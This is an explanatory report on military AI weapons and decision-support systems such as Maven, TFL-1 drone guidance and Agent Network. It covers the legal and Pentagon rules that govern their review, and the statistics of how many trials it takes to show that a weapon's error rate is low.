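# AI weapons: whether humans can judge how safe they are

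## AI weapons and the people who must judge them

An AI weapon is a weapon, or a tool that picks or ranks targets for weapons, in which machine learning affects who or what is attacked. In machine learning, engineers supply many labelled examples, such as pictures or recordings, and an automatic procedure adjusts a program until its outputs fit the labels. AI weapons include drones that cost a few hundred dollars and software platforms with tens of thousands of users, and armed forces already use both. People disagree about whether anyone can tell beforehand how often such systems will go wrong and whom the errors will hurt.

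An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone activates it, selects and engages targets without further human action. A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the decision to strike to a person. Neither has to use machine learning. In *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) distinguish autonomy from AI with the example of an anti-personnel mine, which explodes when someone steps on it but contains no AI. They add that decision-support software may greatly increase civilian deaths even though people remain in charge of it, so rules that cover only autonomous weapons could miss it.

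### Four kinds of system

A criticism of one type of military AI often doesn't apply to another, as Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"*, so it helps to have particular machines in mind.

**Drones that steer themselves in the final stretch.** The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers by live video from its camera and loses control when jamming breaks the radio link, which happens most in the final stretch of an attack. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a guidance module, TFL-1, to steer the drone through that stretch. On a drone called the Kolibri, according to the news site DroneXL (2026), the operator marks a target up to 1,000 metres away, which can be a vehicle moving at 80 km/h. The on-board computer then locks on to the target in the camera image and completes the strike, even if the link is lost. Because a person still finds the target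 and commits the drone to it, the Kolibri is an AI weapon but not an autonomous weapon system.

**Defensive systems.** Some missiles arrive too fast for a crew to decide how to respond. The Phalanx gun, which US Navy ships have carried since 1980, detects approaching objects by radar and uses a computer to work out from their speed and course whether they threaten the ship. In automatic mode, it then fires at threats without a further order. Engineers wrote the rules for identifying threats by hand, so Phalanx is autonomous but is not an AI weapon in the sense used here.

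The Fourth Law also makes a $300 machine-learning module for interceptor drones that chase Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukraine. Militarnyi's *Ukraine's Interceptor Drones Receive Modules That Automatically Target Shahed Drones* gives a detection range of 50 to 1,000 metres, depending on the weather, and a stated detection accuracy of 80%. The pilot chooses the direction of interception, and the company plans to add autonomous guidance and an automatic strike decision. A buyer would find the 80% figure hard to use without knowing how many trials produced it, in what weather, and whether the other 20% were Shaheds that the module missed or other aircraft that it mistook for Shaheds.

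**Decision-support systems.** The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which the US data company Palantir builds. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the workflow. The system takes in data from many sources, including satellite and drone images, radar and intercepted signals. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, and the number has grown since. Computer-vision models search the images for objects such as vehicles and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts can confirm or reject the label. A user then selects a target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The user compares them by time to strike,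 distance and fuel, orders the attack from the same screen and watches the result through the sensor feeds.

The platform produces a map with marked targets and a ranked list of ways to strike them. In late 2024 it added Anthropic's Claude, a large language model, which is software that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how commanders can ask for target lists by category, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and have the system rank the targets by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can review damage reports and generate a new list within minutes. In 2026 the Pentagon moved to remove Claude from its systems after a contract dispute, and any replacement will need its own tests.

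The performance figures that officials and analysts like to cite for Maven are about speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps targeting cell of about 20 people matched a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war on Iran, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Headcounts and strike totals cannot establish that, because they would be the same if a tenth of the targets were wrong.

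**Language-model agents for command.** A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to plan steps, operate other software and keep a memory in pursuit of a goal. The Pentagon announced a set of these agents, called Agent Network, on 25 June 2026, according to the trade site MeriTalk. The official release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". "DOW" stands for Department of War, the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense. The partners are Palantir, a newer firm called Lumbra, and the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America.

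According to the same release, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", which makes it decision support. Its scope is still wide. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the Pentagon office in charge of it, lists the project as running "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to hitting it and checking the damage. A commander who picks one of three options has made a real decision, but agents have already chosen which three to offer. Agents are also harder to predict than the older parts of Maven, where designers fix the order of the steps, because an agent chooses its own steps and may handle the same request differently on two occasions.

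### How widely armed forces use them

By February 2026 the Pentagon had 378 reported uses of AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review by the US Congress's audit office. Many of these uses have no connection with weapons, but the cases the auditors examined included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system for managing weapons fire. Some NATO allies also use Maven.

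On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters under a four-star officer that is to bring drones and robots into all the US services quickly. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it will combine purchasing with operations so that front-line units, engineers and companies can change equipment in fast cycles. The command does not fully exist yet, and a new unified command needs a law from Congress. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's first working capability. According to the memo, the secretary can delegate the powers already available if Congress passes no law. Fast cycles help in beating an enemy who adapts, but they leave less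 time to test each version.

Ukrainian companies already mass-produce cheap autonomous drones. Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025) puts the price of one FPV drone with the TFL-1 module at 18,500 hryvnias, a few hundred dollars. Its earlier article *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025) reports the developer's estimate that its guidance adds only 10 to 20% to the cost of a drone. At these prices, fully testing each new version could cost more than a large batch of the drones.

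Russia seems to have gone further towards full autonomy. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described drones with machine learning as still needing an operator for tasks such as identifying the target. By December 2026 Kryzhanivska (2026) was reporting in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, an opinion article by Dubow (2026), attributes three civilian deaths in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 to a drone that had no connection to its operator and chose its own targets.

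On 2 December, 29 jet-powered drones attacked Kyiv and its suburbs, and nine people died. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that jamming had cut off both satellite navigation and radio control, so the drones attacked essentially "anywhere" under their own guidance. Beskrestnov speaks for one side in the war. He points to the scattered pattern of hits, but one would expect the same pattern from drones that had lost their way to targets chosen in advance.

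Western Europe is moving in the same direction, but in a different way. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, written for the defence publisher Janes, reports that parts of the software behind Maven can connect sensor to weapon automatically once a person has approved the target. A Palantir representative gave the example of a message sent straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, after which the pilot need only confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. Janes understands that some European militaries are further along with this than others.

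### Rules and learned models

Decision-support software dates from the 1970s, and Wood and colleagues write that for a long time its makers built it from hand-written decision trees. For example, a rule for a ship's gun might treat an object as a threat if it approaches faster than 300 metres a second. Anyone who reads that rule can work out what the program will do at 299 or 301 metres a second.

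A learned model contains no such line. It is a function, f(x; θ), in which x stands for the input, say the pixels of a picture, and θ for a long list of numbers called weights, often many millions of them. To train it, engineers collect N pictures x₁ … x_N with correct labels y₁ … y_N, choose a measure of error L, and run a procedure that changes the weights little by little to reduce the average error:

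(1/N) × Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Engineers choose the pictures, the labels and the general shape of the function, but not the weights. Usually no single weight stands for a gun turret or a red cross. The code that runs the finished model is mostly multiplication and addition. With other weights the same code would sort cats from dogs, so an inspector could read every line and learn nothing about how the weapon treats ambulances. That information is in the weights, in a sense. Researchers can trace some of what happens inside such models, but nobody can yet look at a large model's weights and list the pictures it will get wrong.

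The formula covers only the N pictures, so two sets of weights may fit all of them equally well and still give different answers for an ambulance under snow. Testers cannot try every possible picture, because even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take 256^150,528 forms, a number with more than 360,000 digits. The hand-written program has just as many possible inputs, but its rules divide them into groups that an engineer can check one at a time. The tester of a learned model has to test a sample and infer from it how the model will handle the rest.

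The contrast is less sharp in a complete weapon, which combines sensors, networks and many pieces of both kinds of software. Conn and colleagues point out that an error in one component can cause errors in others, and that the links between components are not always direct, so the cause can be hard to find even after a failure.

### What "it works" can mean

Suppose a buyer's specification requires a drone to hit the object it has locked on to in at least 95 of 100 flights. A drone that hits the object in all 100 test flights meets this specification, even if the object was an ambulance in three of them.

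*Reliability* is the probability that a system does what its users intend under stated conditions. This drone is very reliable at the task as the buyer specified it. *Safety* is freedom from unacceptable harm to people who are not lawful targets, including one's own forces, and the drone is clearly unsafe. A drone that never locked on to anything would be safe but unreliable, because it would spare tanks as well as ambulances.

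*Verification* means checking that a system meets its written specification, which the drone does. *Validation* means checking that the specification, and the system built to it, suit the real use. The drone fails validation because nobody wrote down what it may lock on to. If the buyer added a requirement that it lock on only to military vehicles, each time it locked on to an ambulance would also count as a reliability failure, and testers would have to show the camera ambulances to verify the requirement. A reliability figure therefore means little to someone who doesn't know what task it was measured on.

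*Assurance* is justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. After the 100 flights, an official has good reason to believe that the drone will hit targets, but that is considerably less than assurance.

### Who has to judge

In test and evaluation, the tester produces data about a system's behaviour under stated conditions and judges the data against criteria. The tester needs an exact specification and a description of the operating conditions, meaning the places, weather, targets, enemy actions and tasks that the weapon is for. It also helps to know what the developer trained the model on, because a test that reuses the training pictures overstates the model's performance. Conn and colleagues consider a weapon that recognises people by face or posture. Their questions for the tester include whether it can distinguish someone who is wounded or surrendering,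 and whether it still works when people use disguises or decoys. They note that more detailed test data take more time and money, so how much to collect is a trade-off.

The official who approves an AI weapon for fielding has usually seen none of the tests and works from a summary. The official has to know whether the version to be fielded is the one that the testers saw, whether the tests resemble the intended use, and how much risk remains of an unintended engagement, which is a strike on a person or object that the commander did not mean to strike. If that risk is too high in towns, for example, the official could approve the weapon for open country only. Law and military policy require some of these checks.

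A commander is responsible for a particular operation, so an average from a test range is of limited help. A detector that works well over farmland may work badly in a street full of delivery vans. The commander needs to know how the weapon behaves in the place where it will be used and under the jamming there, how far it can travel after launch, and how long it will keep searching. With a system like Maven, the commander needs to know how old the information behind a recommendation is and whether anyone has checked it.

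The operator has one target and perhaps a few seconds to decide. They need to know what the system's typical mistakes look like on the screen, what else to check, how to call off the attack and when it becomes too late to do so. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 1,000 metres in 36 seconds. If the operator of a Kolibri locks on at that distance and the link then fails, an ambulance could pull up beside the target before the drone arrives, and the operator could not stop the attack.

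The question of whether humans can judge how safe these weapons are therefore has two parts: whether anyone can produce adequate evidence of how a weapon will behave, and whether the person using it can act on that evidence with the time and information available.

An operator may be unable to judge a weapon's safety either because good evidence doesn't exist or because they have never seen it or have no time to apply it. The company selling the TFL-1 module claims two to four times as many successful hits, but the news site Defence Matters notes that nobody has published independent test data, so even a careful operator has only the seller's figures to go on. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that human approval of targets could become "a mere formality" as people come to rely on the machine's output.

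Agent Network raises both questions. The Pentagon has promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for it. But a defence intelligence official from outside the programme told Defense One, in *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), that offices across the department were encouraging people to build their own agents. The official said that tracking each agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

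## What law and military rules require to be known before use

No treaty deals specifically with AI weapons, so the general law of war applies to them. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions and has more than 170 member states. The United States never ratified it, but it reviews its weapons under Pentagon directives.

### The treaty rules

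Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". It prescribes no tests, so the state chooses the method, and no one has to publish the result. A lawyer reviewing a new kind of bullet can look at the wounds it makes, but a lawyer reviewing a learned model depends almost entirely on what the testers measured. The Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews recommends a fresh review when a state modifies a weapon, but it was almost certainly not written for drones that get a retrained model every few weeks.

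Three other rules apply to each attack. *Distinction* means attackers may aim only at combatants and military objects, and may not use a weapon they cannot direct at a specific military target. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precautions* require those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military.

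None of these rules specifies an error rate, and it would be hard to set one because the same rate can lead to very different results in different places. Suppose a weapon attacks every vehicle its detector marks as military, and the detector finds nine out of ten military vehicles but mistakes one in 200 civilian vehicles for a military one. On a desert road with ten vehicles of each kind, it would on average mark 9 military vehicles and 0.05 civilian ones, so about one attack in 180 would hit civilians. In a town with ten military vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones, it would mark 9 military vehicles and 5 civilian ones, so more than a third of the attacks would hit civilians. A commander could probably defend using this weapon on the road, but using it in the town would look indiscriminate. To tell the two cases apart, the commander needs to know the detector's error rate and roughly how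 many military and civilian vehicles are in the area.

Lawyers judge a commander on the information reasonably available at the time. But the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets arguably includes finding out how well the weapon recognises them, so armed forces may not benefit from never measuring its error rate.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's rules are more specific. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive does not cover mines, cyber tools or systems that are not weapons.

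Software like Maven is a borderline case. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* objects that people still read the directive as a rule about drones and munitions, even though software increasingly decides what those weapons attack. It proposes to count as an autonomous weapon any agent, including software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. CSIS expects this definition to cover every agent whose actions can lead to a kill, but it would still exclude software that recommends a target and waits for a person to approve it.

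The directive's best-known requirement is that a weapon's design must let the people who command and operate it exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term", because the right level differs between weapons and situations. The primer adds that judgment means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not have to include manual control. On this reading, a commander who releases an autonomous drone over a chosen area for an hour may have exercised appropriate judgment without seeing any of its targets.

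The testing duties are stricter. Testers must establish with "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts to it, and that it is robust enough to minimise failures and their consequences. The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get new input from the operator. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and, if engineers change the system after its first operational tests, check that the change has not damaged critical safety features.

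The directive's glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than avoiding all risk by never attacking. The directive also makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so the drafters evidently expected someone to produce numbers. The public text gives no figures for these thresholds or for what counts as "acceptable".

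An autonomous weapon also needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development, and of three again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Before fielding, they have to verify among other things that:

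- tests have assessed the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions, to a standard that fits the consequences of an unintended engagement
- commanders and operators have demonstrated that they can exercise appropriate judgment with it
- someone is monitoring changes in the environment, the input data and the use of the weapon that could lead to failures
- engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour
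- operators have adequate training and can understand the controls
- lawyers have completed their review

A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those officials approved. Retraining a drone's machine-learning model can change which vehicles the drone attacks without changing any code, so officials may not know whether the new version substantially differs until someone has tested it.

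The directive exempts some weapons from the senior review, though the testing requirements still apply to them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, so an American version of the Kolibri drone would be too. The exemption also covers weapons, such as Phalanx, that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment, not people. Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in a similar way are exempt, as are non-lethal weapons, such as jammers, that act on equipment without physical force. A drone that chooses its own targets, as some Russian drones reportedly do, would need the senior review.

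The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive lists the testing duties and the legal review separately, so on paper they still apply after a waiver, but senior officials no longer have to check that someone has carried them out.

### The revision of 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. In the order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump accuses earlier administrations of "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. The order also calls for rigorous testing, and gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. They have to publish these methods only "where appropriate", so the methods may stay secret.

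The new directive was due on 3 September 2026. By early December there was no public sign of it, although the Pentagon may have issued it without releasing the text. The 2023 version is therefore the latest that outsiders can read, and they cannot tell whether the testing requirements will become stricter or looser.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, expects the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons to become looser. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes a letter of 12 June in which Gallego warned that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also argued that an enemy would have a reason to trick hastily fielded American weapons into killing people in an allied country, because that country might then close its bases or airspace to US forces.

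According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and send them a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. A law for the 2026 fiscal year also requires it to notify them of waivers. According to a summary in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, the notice must give the reason for the waiver, its expected duration and a description of the weapon, but the summary does not list test results. The Pentagon has 30 days to send the notice and may put details in a classified annex.

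Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed want to put much of the directive into law so that a defense secretary could not rewrite it. Their bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, would extend the review to AI capabilities that are not themselves weapons, apparently including decision-support software. The under secretary for research and engineering would decide on approval and consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding. The bill calls for tests "to a sufficient standard", again without giving a number. Each verification would last three years and also cover any "substantially similar variant", which is lenient for software that changes monthly.

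One exception in the bill would let the secretary use a weapon that no operator continuously monitors. It applies if the secretary finds the weapon "safer and more reliable" for the task than verified alternatives with continuous human supervision, and no congressional defence committee objects within 30 days. The directive has no such standard of comparison. However, the bill's testing duties apply only to systems under its general policy, and the exceptions remove a weapon from that policy. Read literally, the bill would require an unsupervised weapon to pass the comparison once and would then exempt it from the later tests.

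*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee put most of the Coons–Reed text into its draft of the 2027 defence bill. The committee's version would also require the Pentagon to record how a system selected its targets and to collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. Testers could learn from the near misses, which are much more common than disasters. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. The bill was still not law on 8 December 2026, the date on the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

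### Britain, the Red Cross and the UN talks

Britain's main rulebook is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It applies to AI throughout the ministry's work, so it covers targeting software whether or not that software counts as a weapon. Project teams must assess an AI system's risks and keep evidence about it from design to retirement, and senior officers answer for its responsible use. British policy also requires AI systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". Whoever wants to use a system must therefore show that it meets this standard, but the policy, like the American rules, does not specify how much reliability is enough. Britain has ratified Additional Protocol I, so its weapons also need an Article 36 review.

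The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, would go further. Since 2021 it has urged states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, however accurate they are. For all others it wants limits on the targets, the area, the duration and the number of strikes, along with human supervision. Under the first ban, a state could not use an autonomous weapon without testing it well enough to predict its effects. But the word "sufficiently" is open to dispute, and the Red Cross has not set a number for it either.

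States have discussed rules for autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. At the November 2026 review conference, they failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law covers these weapons. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

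The conference gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. Some countries had objected to "negotiate", the conference's president, Julien Thöni, told the news agency AFP (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). States will decide whether to make the text binding only at the end of the drafting. Thöni expects the group to work out which weapons the law of war forbids and which it merely regulates. Testers will get no new standard from the talks for at least the next two years.

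### Meaningful human control

The Red Cross and many of the states that want a treaty call for "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The British campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision, popularized the phrase from 2013, but no definition is generally accepted. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a useful one in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). Their definition requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, with enough information about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that the attack is lawful. It also requires that the weapon is designed and tested to be controllable, and that operators are trained to control it.

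An operator may have ten seconds to veto a strike on a map marker labelled "missile launcher, 91%", with no live video and nobody to ask. If 10 out of every 100 such markers are wrong, and the operator vetoes 20 of the 100 without being able to tell good markers from bad ones, the vetoes will on average stop 18 correct strikes and 2 mistaken ones. Of the 80 strikes that go ahead, 8 will be mistaken, which is still 10%. The vetoes reduce the number of strikes but not the error rate. The operator can formally stop every attack, but has no meaningful control by Horowitz and Scharre's definition, because the decision is not an informed one.

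A commander can control the system by choosing the area and hour of its use, if they know how often the software makes mistakes in such places. Over open sea, with no civilian ships for a hundred kilometres, a commander may know enough to make the veto unnecessary. The system's safety then depends wholly on the commander's evidence, not on the person who holds the veto.

Directive 3000.09 treats two versions of this case differently, even though the operator knows equally little in both. If the strike goes ahead unless the operator objects, the weapon is autonomous and, outside the exempt defensive uses, needs the senior review. If the software waits for the operator to click "approve", the weapon would probably count as semi-autonomous and not need the review. The directive requires clear controls and feedback on the system's status, but not a separate way to check the target.

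### What to compare an AI weapon with

Officials who must decide whether an error rate is acceptable need something to compare it with. They could use the error rate of a human soldier, the error rate of weapons that armed forces already use, or a fixed limit.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case for comparing AI weapons with soldiers in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). Soldiers get tired, frightened and angry, and they sometimes kill people they shouldn't, yet states may lawfully send them into battle. On this argument, if a machine would make fewer such mistakes in the same situation, using it would reduce harm and forbidding it would be perverse.

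It is difficult to compare an AI weapon's error rate with a soldier's because armed forces seldom have good figures for how often soldiers make mistakes. It is also hard to test both in the same situation. A soldier who is unsure about a vehicle can wait, move closer or ask someone, but an attack drone with a few minutes of battery left cannot. A model that mistakes a certain type of ambulance for a troop carrier will also do so in every drone that runs it, whereas one soldier's misjudgment stays with that soldier.

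A weapon that makes fewer mistakes per attack can still cause more harm if it lets a force attack more often. A force that makes 100 attacks with a 2% error rate hits two wrong targets. If a new system halves the error rate but lets the force make 300 attacks, it will hit three. This is a realistic worry because speed is the main selling point of systems like Maven. Some people also reject the idea that a low error rate could ever be enough. The Red Cross objects to machines that target people partly on grounds of human dignity, a concern that better accuracy does not address.

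A comparison with existing weapons is easier because testers can try both weapons on the same range and compare the results. The US government's case for autonomy relies on this kind of comparison. A 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service argues that automated targeting can strike military objects more accurately and with less risk to civilians. The result depends heavily on which existing weapon is used for comparison. Almost any guided drone looks safe beside unguided artillery, but the same drone may look dangerous beside one with an alert pilot and a good video link. The rule of precautions favours the stricter comparison because it requires attackers to choose the feasible option that does less harm to civilians.

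A fixed limit, such as one unintended engagement per 1,000 attacks, would be the simplest to enforce, and nobody could relax it by pointing to the bad conduct of others. But a limit that suits a drone that attacks other drones over fields would be far too lax for one that attacks vehicles in a city. The most defensible approach is probably to compare each weapon with the best available alternative and also set a fixed limit for each type of use. Both require measuring the weapon's error rate under realistic conditions.

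The core argument for rigorous testing before deployment is that a state has to weigh the civilian harm it expects from an attack, and with a learned model that estimate has to come from tests. The state therefore has to run the tests before the weapon can kill anyone.

The strongest objection is that delay also leads to deaths. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", but its concern is that Russia is learning faster than the United States. The humanitarian argument is that better weapons would spare civilians. Suppose a force makes 100 attacks a month and hits the wrong target in 5% of them. If a new weapon would cut that to 3%, testing it for six months would result in 12 more mistaken attacks than using it immediately. But if the new weapon's true rate is 8%, the same delay would prevent 18 mistaken attacks. Nobody knows before the tests which calculation applies.

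So the objection succeeds only where there is already some reason to believe the new weapon is safer, or where a mistake would do little harm compared with doing nothing. Interceptor drones come closest to meeting this test. Every Shahed that gets through may kill people in their homes, while an interceptor that loses its target over empty fields will usually hurt nobody. A state could reasonably field such a drone early in places where no friendly aircraft are flying, and keep testing it there. The case for early use is much weaker for a drone that looks for vehicles in a town, because its mistakes would harm the same civilians whom the delay is supposed to endanger.

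## How many trials it takes to show that a weapon is safe

Whatever error rate officials accept, someone has to show that the weapon stays below it. The obvious way is to run many trials and count the weapon's mistakes. Probability theory gives the minimum number of trials needed, which is very large when the limit is strict.

### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability that a weapon makes an unintended engagement in one trial. Each trial has to give the weapon a chance to attack the wrong thing, for example by putting an ambulance near the target. The probability of no unintended engagement is 1 − p in one trial and (1 − p)^n in n independent trials.

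After n clean trials, testers can ask how bad the weapon could be and still have had a reasonable chance of such a run. By convention they rule out any value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the 95% upper bound, which solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n.

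A weapon that goes wrong one time in ten would get through 29 trials without a mistake 4.7% of the time. So 29 trials without a mistake support a claim of 90% reliability but not much more, and 100 support a claim of only 97%.

If one trial fails, testers have to add the probability of exactly one failure, and the equation becomes (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05. They can't discard the failure and restart the count, because almost any weapon would pass if they did that often enough.

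| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

Even at a limit of 1 error per 10,000 civilian vehicles, a detector sweeping a town with 1,000 of them would mistake one for a military vehicle in about one sweep out of ten.

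The 95% describes the test, not the weapon. Out of 100 weapons that each go wrong one time in ten, about five would pass the 29-trial test by luck. Good weapons can also fail the test. A weapon with a true error rate of 1 in 20,000, half the strictest limit in the table, would get through 30,000 trials without a mistake only 22% of the time. To have an 80% chance of doing so, it would need a true error rate of about 1 in 134,000.

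### What a programme can afford

At 18,500 hryvnias each, 30,000 Ukrainian FPV drones with the TFL-1 module would cost 555 million hryvnias, or roughly $13 million. Testers could spend much less by removing the warheads and reusing the drones. But the trials would still take 600 days at 50 flights a day, and the developer would probably have replaced the software many times by then.

Expensive weapons cost too much to test tens of thousands of times. Firing 30,000 missiles at $1 million each would cost $30 billion. Missile programmes usually fire dozens of live rounds before fielding, and 59 shots without a failure support a reliability of 95%.

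Testers can run the recognition software alone on 30,000 stored pictures overnight and at little expense. But this tests only one component of the weapon, and the pictures may not amount to 30,000 independent trials.

### When the bound stops holding

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that test conditions match those in use, and that the system stays the same.

Suppose testers fly a drone 3,000 times past each of ten civilian vehicles. They learn about only ten vehicles from these 30,000 flights. If the drone's model always mistakes a certain kind of delivery van for a troop carrier, and that van isn't among the ten, more flights past the same ten won't reveal the mistake. Even if the ten vehicles were chosen at random and the model got them all right, it could still get 26% of vehicles wrong.

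The tests also have to include each kind of situation about as often as it will occur in use. Any difference between test data and data in use, called distribution shift, can make the measured error rate wrong, and an enemy will create such differences on purpose. For example, a certain pattern of camouflage netting over a civilian truck might fool a detector but occur by chance only once in 10,000 encounters. An enemy who discovers this and wants the weapon to kill civilians can put the netting on every tenth truck. The error rate then rises to about one in ten, even though the weapon has not changed since it passed the test.

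A software update breaks the assumption that the system stays the same. If a model passes 30,000 trials and its developer then retrains it, 1,000 clean trials of the new version show only that its error rate is below about 3 in 1,000. To claim more, testers have to assume that retraining did not make the model worse. That assumption is risky even in ordinary software, where engineers can see which lines they changed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do, and the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be to run the software for a long time afterwards.

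### The results on critical software

Engineers who write software for aircraft and nuclear plants ran into this problem decades ago, with much stricter limits. Civil airliners, for example, have to keep catastrophic failures below one in a billion flying hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for such rates. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so a tester running one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for a single failure. With ten copies, which they considered the most that budgets usually allow for such systems, the expected wait is still 114,000 years.

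Butler and Finelli also examined a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Testers could then measure each version's failure rate separately and use those rates to calculate how often the vote would fail. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every team to handle correctly.

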